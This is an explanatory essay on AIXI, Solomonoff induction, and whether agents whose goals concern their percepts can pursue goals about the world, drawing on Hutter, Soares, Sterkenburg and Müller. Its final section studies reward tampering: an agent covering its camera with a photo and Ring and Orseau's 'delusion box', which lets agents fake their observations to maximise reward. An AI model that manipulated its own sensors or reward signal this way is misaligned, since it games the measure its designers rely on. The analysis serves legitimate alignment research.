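# AIXI's beliefs about perceptions, and agents whose beliefs are about the world

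## What does AIXI believe, and what would an agent with beliefs about the world believe instead?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of predicting sequences from an unknown source with decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected outcome. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and it serves mainly as a standard of comparison. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for single agents that learn from reward, and in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) it marks the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence.

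AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and output its perceptions, and it values only a number inside those perceptions. Critics, including researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that a real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and that its goals usually concern that world. They want a theory for such agents. A *perception-based agent* has hypotheses about its own percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent receives at one step. A *world-based agent* has hypotheses about a world that contains or produces the agent and its percepts.

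### Solomonoff induction

It is easiest to start with prediction alone. A predictor sees a sequence of bits, one at a time, and before each bit it must give a probability that the bit will be 1. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes Solomonoff's method in roughly these steps:

1. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Every program that prints bits on this machine is a hypothesis about the sequence.
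2. Give a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.
3. After each new bit, throw out every program that printed a different bit in that position, or printed nothing there.
4. Predict 1 with a probability equal to the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1.

The total weight of the programs whose output begins with a string $x$ is the universal prior of $x$:

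$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, and $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) equivalently describes $\xi(x)$ as the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when its input is coin flips instead of a program. Short programs get more weight because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

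To see why this works, suppose that some program of $K$ bits prints the true sequence forever. The surviving weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, because this program never drops out. Whenever the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the surviving weight disappears, so this can happen at most $K$ times. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, it can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs. The length of the shortest program for a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity.

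The result extends to sources that involve chance. If the bits come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$, the expected squared difference between the method's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, is less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Hutter credits this bound to Solomonoff. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

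There is a wrinkle in the word "probability". Some programs print a few bits and then run on forever in silence. A program that prints 01 and stalls gives probability 1 to the string 01, but probability 0 to both 010 and 011. With programs like this in the mixture, the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of what came before. A *semimeasure* is a probability assignment that permits such a shortfall:

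$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string. The missing part is the chance that no further percept comes, which some theorists read as the chance that the agent dies. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is doubtful about such readings. He regards the semimeasure mainly as a formal necessity. No computable probability distribution can give every other one at least a fixed fraction of its probability, whereas the wider class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below does have members that do this for the whole class.

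The method cannot be made computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. So a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot itself be computable.

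The method's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out that any universal machine can imitate another by adding a fixed prefix to each program. Switching machines therefore changes program lengths by a bounded amount, and Hutter treats the dependence as slight. But Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two machines give a particular sequence can differ by any factor. The long-run guarantee holds for either machine, but the early predictions may differ.

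### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions to the predictor. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The observation might be a camera image. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) suggests a reward of +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

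An environment, in AIXI's sense, is a rule for the probability of percepts given actions. The usual notation is $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$: the probability of percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The rule has to be a *chronological semimeasure*. "Chronological" means that percepts up to time $t$ do not depend on actions after $t$, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) spells out. The semimeasure part carries over from prediction, in the form that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use:

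$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \ge \sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

AIXI considers every rule of this kind that a program can approximate from below, and mixes them all:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) the weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, with $K(\nu)$ the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. Hutter's original paper shows that this mixture agrees, up to a constant factor, with a plainer sum over deterministic programs $q$ with weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are themselves mixtures of deterministic ones. The plainer sum allows Hutter to write AIXI in one line, which is easier to follow in two pieces. Let $m$ be the agent's last cycle. The first piece is the total weight $W$ of the programs that answer a given series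 of actions with a given series of percepts:

$$W(a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second is the choice of action in cycle $k$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, W(a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m})$$

This second formula is easiest to read from the right. Each term covers one complete life of $m$ cycles, in which the first $k-1$ cycles are the actual history and the rest are imagined. $W$ is the total weight of all programs that would print exactly those percepts in reply to those actions. Programs that would not reproduce the actual history contribute nothing, so the formula needs no separate step to eliminate false hypotheses. It multiplies $W$ by the reward still to come in that life. Then it works backwards from cycle $m$, adding over the percepts that might arrive and choosing the best action at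 each point. The maximisations and sums alternate because the agent will have seen each percept before it picks its next action.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs still fit what AIXI has perceived. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 5 bits long and does the reverse. Going left scores 2⁻³ = 1/8 and going right scores 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, so AIXI goes left. When more cycles remain, an action's score also includes the value of what its outcome would reveal, since later choices can use that information.

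AIXI's guarantees for acting are weaker than those for prediction. Its predictions converge along the history it actually experiences, but Hutter concedes that no acting agent can satisfy reward bounds like those he gives for prediction. He shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites later work in which AIXI never comes to act optimally because its universal prior, which sets its starting weights, is badly chosen.

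### What AIXI takes for granted

In Hutter's 2003 presentation, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter calls these work tapes "mutually inaccessible". Soares pictures the same arrangement as a complete separation except for two slits, one for incoming sensory data and one for outgoing motor signals.

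This is the *Cartesian boundary*, the assumption that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances. According to Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI believes that its policy, the rule by which it acts, is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. *The Problem with AIXI*, an online dialogue between a defender of the model and a critic, compares the world as AIXI pictures it to a "qualia factory", a mechanism that exists to produce experiences for the agent. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two exchange signals. In the later debate, an *embedded agent* is one that the world itself computes and can change.

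The channels are fixed as well. Hutter assumes a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, bounded rewards, a last cycle $m$, and an agent and environment that strictly alternate turns. A new sensor or a loose wire can show up only as a change in what comes through the existing channels. The assumptions are otherwise mild. The environment's rules may change over time, its distant past may matter, and the percepts may hide most of its state, because AIXI takes the whole history into account.

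AIXI also has unlimited computation. It sums over infinitely many programs, and its own decisions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe. Hutter describes AIXI as computable only in the limit, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but cannot determine when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter add that exact AIXI, with no allowance for small errors, may be harder still. A bounded version called AIXI*tl* outperforms every program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, but it needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps.

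*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sums up these assumptions with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, he can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but the paper lists open problems for Emmy and gives no comparable equation.

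### Three separate choices

Giving AIXI beliefs about the world involves three separate design choices: what the hypotheses range over, what the goal ranges over, and where the agent is.

AIXI's hypotheses are about its percepts, given its actions. An agent with beliefs about the world has hypotheses about worlds, or whole histories of worlds, and predicts its percepts from what happens in them. The set of candidate worlds has to include the real one, and Soares stresses that nobody knows which set is sure to do so. The set of all Turing machines may be large enough, since current physics seems computable to any finite precision. But physics once seemed Newtonian, so our current view of it may also be wrong.

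AIXI's goal is the sum of the rewards in its percepts, whereas a world-based goal is a function of what happens in the world. Soares gives the example of an agent that is meant to make diamond. Its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. To compute that score from a hypothesis, someone first has to find the carbon atoms in it. Locating, in a learned model, the things a goal refers to is called *ontology identification*.

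AIXI itself appears in none of its hypotheses. It is outside them, connected by the channels through which each hypothesis receives actions and sends back percepts. A world-based agent has to work out which part of a hypothetical world it is, and what would happen if that part acted differently. A claim about what would follow from an action the agent may not take is a *counterfactual*, and it is hard to define in a deterministic world, where only one action ever occurs. At the extreme, in a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that Wyeth and Hutter describe, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

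Each of these choices can be changed without the other. Soares at one point assumes a crisp boundary and clear channels, and argues that putting reward in the percepts still goes wrong. An agent that earns reward whenever smiling faces appear on its video feed will very likely put a photo of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The fault in that case is in the goal, since the boundary is assumed to be intact. Wyeth and Hutter make the opposite change. Their variant, joint AIXI, keeps the reward in the percept but uses hypotheses in which a single process generates both the actions and the percepts.

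Confusing the choices leads to claims that are too strong. Defining the utility function over a world-model doesn't guarantee that the agent can find itself in the model. A function that counts diamonds, for example, can rank every possible world without indicating which part of any of them is the agent. A reader commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* proposed such a definition, expecting that the agent could then find itself and that this would immediately remove the problem of self-modelling.

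### A lamp, a camera and a photo

A simplified version of Soares's photo example illustrates the difference. A room has a lamp, which is on or off, and a photo of a lit lamp may cover the agent's camera. The agent's percept is a single bit, which is 1 if the photo is in place or the lamp is on, and 0 otherwise. For now, nothing in the room changes and the agent only watches.

Consider a perception-based agent first. Four short programs, with lengths invented for the purpose, can stand in for the infinite list:

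| Program prints | Length | Starting weight | Share after one 1 | Share after two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 forever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 once, then 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first percept is 1, which rules out the program that prints only zeros. The other three programs have a combined weight of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Dividing each weight by that total gives the shares in the fourth column, so the agent expects another 1 with probability 1/2. A second 1 leaves only one program, and the agent is then certain of every later percept.

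A world-based agent distributes its belief over states of the room. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 1/4 for each:

| Lamp | Photo over camera | Percept | Before | After one 1 | After two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | no | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| off | no | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| on | yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| off | yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

By Bayes's rule, each state's new probability is its old one times the chance of the percept in that state, divided by the total chance of the percept, which is 3/4. The first 1 rules out an unlit lamp in plain view. The probability that the lamp is on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the probability that the photo is in place. More 1s would not change either probability, because a 1 is equally likely in all three remaining states.

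After two steps, both agents predict an unbroken run of 1s. The world-based agent reaches this prediction a step earlier only because it assumed from the start that the room does not change. It still gives a one-in-three chance that the lamp is dark behind a photo, a possibility that the perception-based agent's four programs cannot represent.

The real AIXI has a far richer list of programs, and some of them do simulate a room. One might simulate a lit lamp in front of an open lens, and another an unlit lamp behind a photo. Both print 1 forever, so neither is ever ruled out, and the ratio of their weights stays fixed by their lengths. To make predictions, AIXI's formula adds the two weights together, and it has no term for whether the simulated lamp is lit.

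The difference matters once the agent has a goal. Three of the four states satisfy "the percept is 1", but only two satisfy "the lamp is on". The extra state is the one where the photo covers a dark lamp, and an agent able to move the photo could bring it about.

The table of room states is only a step toward a world-based agent, because it leaves out the agent itself. Its hypotheses are about a room, and a goal about the lamp would make sense in it, but the four states don't describe the computer that runs the agent, the cable from the camera or the arm that might lift the photo. If they did, each state would also have to specify whether the computer is running and which program it runs. The percept column would need a *bridge rule*, which gives the percepts an agent gets in a given state of the world and the effects of its actions there.

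## Does learning to predict perceptions amount to learning about the world?

Some of AIXI's programs simulate whole universes, and there is a reasonable argument that these programs come to dominate its predictions. If so, an agent that only tries to predict its percepts ends up with something close to a theory of the world, and it differs less from a world-based agent than the lamp example suggested.

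### A universe inside the program

Suppose a program prints the agent's percepts by simulating the physics of the real world, finding the agent's camera in the simulation, and copying out what it records. The instructions for finding the camera add some bits, but the program's total length is fixed at, say, 10,000 bits. A rival program with no physics in it could list the percepts so far, using about one bit of program for each bit of percept. After 10,100 bits of percepts, the list is about 100 bits longer than the simulation and has about $2^{-100}$ of its weight.

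Rules of thumb fall somewhere in between. A program may encode the rule that the room gets dark every evening, but then it needs extra bits for each exception, such as a power cut. As exceptions accumulate, the program eventually becomes longer than a simulation that gets them right without corrections.

The universal prior gives less weight to longer programs, regardless of how long they take to run. The amount of computation therefore doesn't count against a program that computes every galaxy in order to predict one camera's input. That program may even be shorter than one that computes only the room the camera is in, because the contents of a room take many bits to describe and the laws of physics may take few.

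This argument depends on the real world being computable. It also shows only that a simulated world is among the best predictors of the percepts, not that every good predictor must simulate a world.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

Researchers who study learning agents often use a model called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of states that the agent cannot see. Each action moves the system from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the new state determines how likely each observation is. The agent therefore tracks a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the history.

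Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, showed that an agent can make the same predictions without the hidden states. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press the switch and see 0, then look and see 1". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting its observations if the agent takes its actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ whose predictions are always enough to work out the prediction for any other test $t$. In the linear version, this takes only a weighted sum with fixed weights:

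$$P(t \mid h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i(t)\, P(q_i \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history. Their theorem is that any environment with a finite POMDP model also has a linear predictive state representation, and that it needs no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has hidden states.

In the proof, each test has an *outcome vector*, a list of the probabilities that the test succeeds from each of the $n$ hidden states. The prediction for a test is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief state. At most $n$ lists of $n$ numbers can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So we can pick a largest set of tests whose outcome vectors are independent, and it has at most $n$ members. The outcome vector of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs, so the prediction for that test is the same weighted sum of their predictions.

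For example, an agent might observe a lamp through a blurry camera, where the hidden states are on and off. If the agent looks, it sees 1 with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off. If it presses the switch, the lamp changes state and the agent sees 0 either way. The tests "look and see 1" and "look and see 0" have the outcome vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). These vectors are linearly independent, so the two tests are enough.

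The two predictions always add up to 1, so we only need to track one number: $p$, the probability that a look would now show 1. If $b$ is the probability that the lamp is on, then $p = 0.2 + 0.6b$. Putting this into Bayes's rule gives three updates in which $b$ no longer appears:

$$\text{press: } p \to 1-p \qquad \text{look, see 1: } p \to 1 - \frac{0.16}{p} \qquad \text{look, see 0: } p \to \frac{0.16}{1-p}$$

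| Latest step | Probability that the lamp is on | $p$, the probability that a look shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| look, see 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| look, see 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| press, see 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| look, see 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

An agent that tracks only the last column predicts exactly as well as one that tracks the middle column. The two predictions also determine the probabilities of other tests. For example, the probability that the next two looks both show 1 is always $0.84p - 0.16(1-p)$.

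*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the prediction for that test after that history. A linear representation needs as many tests as the table has linearly independent columns, a number called the table's rank. A POMDP with $k$ hidden states always gives a rank of at most $k$, but a system with a low rank may not have a small POMDP. The paper cites a system of rank 3, due to Herbert Jaeger, that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. Predictive representations can handle it because their weights may be negative, like the one with the minus sign in the formula above, whereas the probabilities inside a POMDP may not. So for prediction, models that refer only to actions and observations lose nothing and cover more systems than finite POMDPs do.

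If no test can distinguish two hidden states, a predictive state representation drops the difference between them. The prediction for a test adds up contributions from all the hidden states, and the total does not show how much each state contributed. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) describes this summing as an implicit marginalisation.

The room with the photo shows how much this representation leaves out. If the agent only watches, all three states that produce a 1 behave alike in every test, so they merge. If the agent also has an arm that can lift the photo, the test "lift the photo and see 1" succeeds when the lamp is on and fails when it is off. The representation then distinguishes a dark lamp behind a photo from a lit lamp, and needs three tests instead of two. So a perception-based agent can represent the dark lamp as a prediction of what it would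 see if it lifted the photo. A lit lamp behind a photo and a lit lamp in plain view stay merged, because every test has the same result in both.

This assumes that the model covers actions the agent might not take. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) extends predictive states to the agent's own actions and to the combined stream of actions and observations, and finds that the three kinds of state generally differ. It also distinguishes a model of what would follow each possible action from a model of what will follow if the agent keeps its current policy. If the agent never lifts the photo, a model of the combined stream can fit the record perfectly without determining what lifting it would reveal.

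### World models in competent agents

Predictive representations show how much a predictor can leave out. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if nobody built a model into it.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the current state at every step and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal requires some state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best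 achievable chance.

Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other given state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is one half, a perfect agent needs depth 51 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one needs depth 101 for the same guarantee. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, even the perfect agent needs depth 5,001.

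We get the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a sticky switch turns on a lamp 35% of the time, and we want to infer this figure from the agent's behavior. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: move left first and then have the lamp come on at most $k$ times in 20 presses, or move right first and then have it come on more than $k$ times. A perfect agent's first move shows which result is more likely. The probability of more than 6 successes is about 58%, and of more than 7 about 40%. So the agent moves right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7, and we can infer that the true figure is near 6/20 or 7/20.

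The theorem requires long-range goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They tested a simplified version of their method with longer goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because they failed completely at some goals of every depth, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate in the formula.

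This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem, which people often quote as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, and such a policy could take the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers the real transition probabilities, although it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. Those probabilities also don't settle every causal question. If two features of the environment change at the same step, the probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other.

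The assumption that the agent sees the state is a serious restriction when applied to AIXI, whose percepts may leave out most of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random. The error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided that $\delta$ is below one half.

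The extended theorem covers even worlds in which every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the real states. To make the right first move, the agent has to respond to the real probabilities, even if it never finds out whether it succeeded. After that it can move at random until the required events have happened, since the theorem has no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that such a penalty might make the result false. He also notes that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

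AIXI's goal is a sum of rewards in its percepts, so it is a goal about percepts rather than about the world. The theorems give good reason to think that an agent with many long-range goals about the world has to learn how the world works. They don't show the same for an agent whose only goals are about its percepts, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could recover from such an agent. The theorems also assume that the agent receives goals already stated in terms of the environment's states, so they assume, rather than explain, how the agent's internal terms match up with those states.

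### What correct predictions leave open

Some pairs of worlds produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, so the agent can never use evidence to tell them apart. An agent whose beliefs are about the world has this problem too. In the lamp room, its two-to-one odds that the lamp was lit came entirely from its starting assumptions.

Successful prediction is also only limited evidence that any of the hypotheses is true. Sterkenburg gives a bound on a mixture's *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. If a hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most $-\log w$, or 1,000 bits for a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The bound holds for every sequence, including those that none of the hypotheses generated, so a mixture can predict nearly as well as its best member even when all of its members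 are false.

Whether AIXI's hypotheses contain universes depends partly on how we describe them. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that, under suitable conditions on the machines and the weights, mixing programs and mixing semimeasures produce exactly the same class of predictors. A hypothesis that is a program may have a simulated lamp in its memory, but a semimeasure is only a rule that assigns probabilities to strings of percepts, with no internal parts that could include a lamp. We cannot tell from the predictions alone which description to take seriously.

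Even if we take the programs seriously, their parts aren't labeled with what they represent. One program might store a 1 when its simulated lamp is lit, while another might store a 0 and flip the bit before printing. Both print the same percepts, and neither has a label showing that the bit stands for a lamp. The update rules for $p$ in the earlier example fit a lamp in front of a blurry camera and a screen showing recordings of a lamp equally well. This is a problem if we want the agent to care about the lamp and not about the screen.

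### Does simplicity settle the matter?

A defender of the universal prior can answer that it gives more weight to shorter programs among those that fit the percepts, and that simpler accounts of the world may be more likely to be true.

Sterkenburg argues that the mathematics gives this answer little support. The convergence result depends on *dominance*, which means that, for each hypothesis, the mixture gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Preferring short programs is one way to achieve dominance, but the proof doesn't use that preference. The same class of predictors can also be defined by feeding a universal machine random bits from a source other than fair coin flips. The neat correspondence between short programs and high probabilities then disappears, but the convergence result still holds.

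The choice of universal machine adds to the problem. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, which guarantees convergence with probability 1 when the percepts come from a computable source. But assuming that the source is computable is itself making a claim about nature, one that Sterkenburg thinks is hard to evaluate.

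Some researchers treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical learning systems should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable choice of machine and limits on computation. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor has the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

He criticizes the use of Solomonoff induction in machine learning and the philosophy of induction, but the criticism also applies to the simulated universe. The universal prior does justify confidence in the eventual predictions, if the percepts have a computable source. It also explains why a simulation outweighs a bare list of percepts, since the list gets longer with each new percept while the simulation stays the same length. But when two simulations print the same percepts, their relative weights depend only on their lengths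 on the chosen machine. Any argument that the shorter one describes the real world must rest on something other than the prior.

### Taking the observer as fundamental

The physicist Markus Müller accepts that percepts don't determine a world behind them, and concludes that physics should start from the observer. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits that holds everything in its memory and its current observations, conscious or not. He postulates that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. The chance $P(y \mid x)$ that an observer in state $x$ will next be in state $y$ depends only on $x$ and $y$, and tends to be high when $y$ is easy to compress given $x$.

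These chances are separate from the observer's beliefs. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of moving into a state of falling, although it can't calculate probabilities and may not have noticed the edge. In AIXI, the universal prior describes what an ideal agent expects, and Müller turns it into a law about what actually happens to observers.

He proves that, under this law, it will appear to observers that they live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that an observer's state is just the record of its percepts so far, and ignore the chance that the percepts stop. The universal prior is a weighted mixture of laws, with more weight on simpler ones. Drawing percepts from it is equivalent to picking one law at random, with odds given by the weights, and then drawing every percept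 from that law. So the record will look as if a single law had produced it. An observer who studies the record will gradually discover that law, even though the postulate does not assume a world that obeys it.

In the same paper, Müller derives an approximate objective reality shared by several observers, which holds in the long run but can fail in extreme cases. The theory appeals partly because it addresses questions that ordinary physics does not settle. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him afterwards. He asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. Another question concerns *Boltzmann brains*, which are observers produced by random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Some cosmological models contain enormous numbers of them, which seems to make it likely that you are one. In Müller's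 theory, their number is irrelevant because only your present state affects what you will see next. He concludes that you should never bet on being one.

Müller's view removes the problem of underdetermination instead of solving it. Suppose a lamp behind a photo is dark and never affects any observer's later state. If observers' states are fundamental, it is hard to see what could make it true that the lamp is dark. Anyone who thinks there is plainly a fact about the lamp will see this as a drawback of the theory.

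Müller discusses a related objection from the patient's doctor, a physicalist, who says that the patient has asked a "non-question". The doctor's reason is that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is no further fact to be uncertain about. Müller replies that this leaves the patient with no guidance in a situation that people may face within a century or so. But a physicalist can accept that the question feels urgent and still deny that it has an answer, since wanting an answer doesn't show that there is one.

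The theory is hard to test on such cases because the simulated patient, if asked, will say he has just woken up from his deathbed whether or not the original patient's experience continued. In *Law without law*, Müller proposes an indirect test, in which success in ordinary physics would lend credibility to the theory's stranger claims. He reports that the theory predicts some basic features of quantum theory, including correlations that no local account in terms of pre-existing properties can explain. This is some support, though existing physics already describes these general features. He also uses quantum theory to motivate starting from the observer, but grants that several consistent interpretations of it keep an observer-independent reality.

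Sterkenburg's point about the choice of machine also applies here. Müller compares the choice of encoding for observer states to the choice of coordinates in general relativity, which is mostly arbitrary and does no harm. He also takes $P$ to be a family of distributions that agree in the long run. His result about an apparent external world concerns long records, so long-run agreement is enough for it. But the patient's question is about a single step from one state to the next, where different distributions in the family may give very different chances.

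## Can an agent defined over perceptions pursue goals about the world?

Suppose the agent in the lamp room can now take one action. The lamp is off and the camera is uncovered. The agent can press the switch, which turns the lamp on with probability 0.9, or put the photo over the camera, which always works. It then receives one percept, which is 1 if the lamp is on or the photo is in place.

| Action | Chance that the percept is 1 | Chance that the lamp is on |
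|---|---|---|
| press the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| place the photo | 1.0 | 0 |

An agent whose utility is the percept places the photo, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. An agent whose utility is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise presses the switch, because 0.9 is more than 0. The two agents may have the same beliefs about the room. Learning more would not change the first agent's choice, since it already knows that the photo will leave the lamp dark.

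A better camera could change that choice. If the photo fooled the camera only 80% of the time, both agents would press the switch. So a goal about percepts can produce the intended behavior, as long as faking the percept is harder than bringing about what it stands for.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents that can easily fake their own observations. They placed a device called a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

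Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utility functions. The *reinforcement-learning agent*, of which AIXI is an example, values the reward in its percepts, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

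$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is one half, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be this confident.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, but the honest route takes ten steps. The box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and the honest route $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ is above 1/128. The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 for each percept it predicts correctly, and it can program the box to output something trivial to predict, such as an endless run of zeros. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still observe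 everything else.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids using the box most of the time. Its utility increases as its history rules out more of its initial hypotheses. The agent writes the box's program itself, so it can already predict the output, and seeing that output rules out very little. The box also hides the environment the agent wants to learn about. This argument covers a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

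The arguments here are not full proofs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof for a related case. If one available action fixes every later reward at a level above any genuine reward, the best policy takes that action whatever the agent believes. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the important practical question is whether an agent has such an action.

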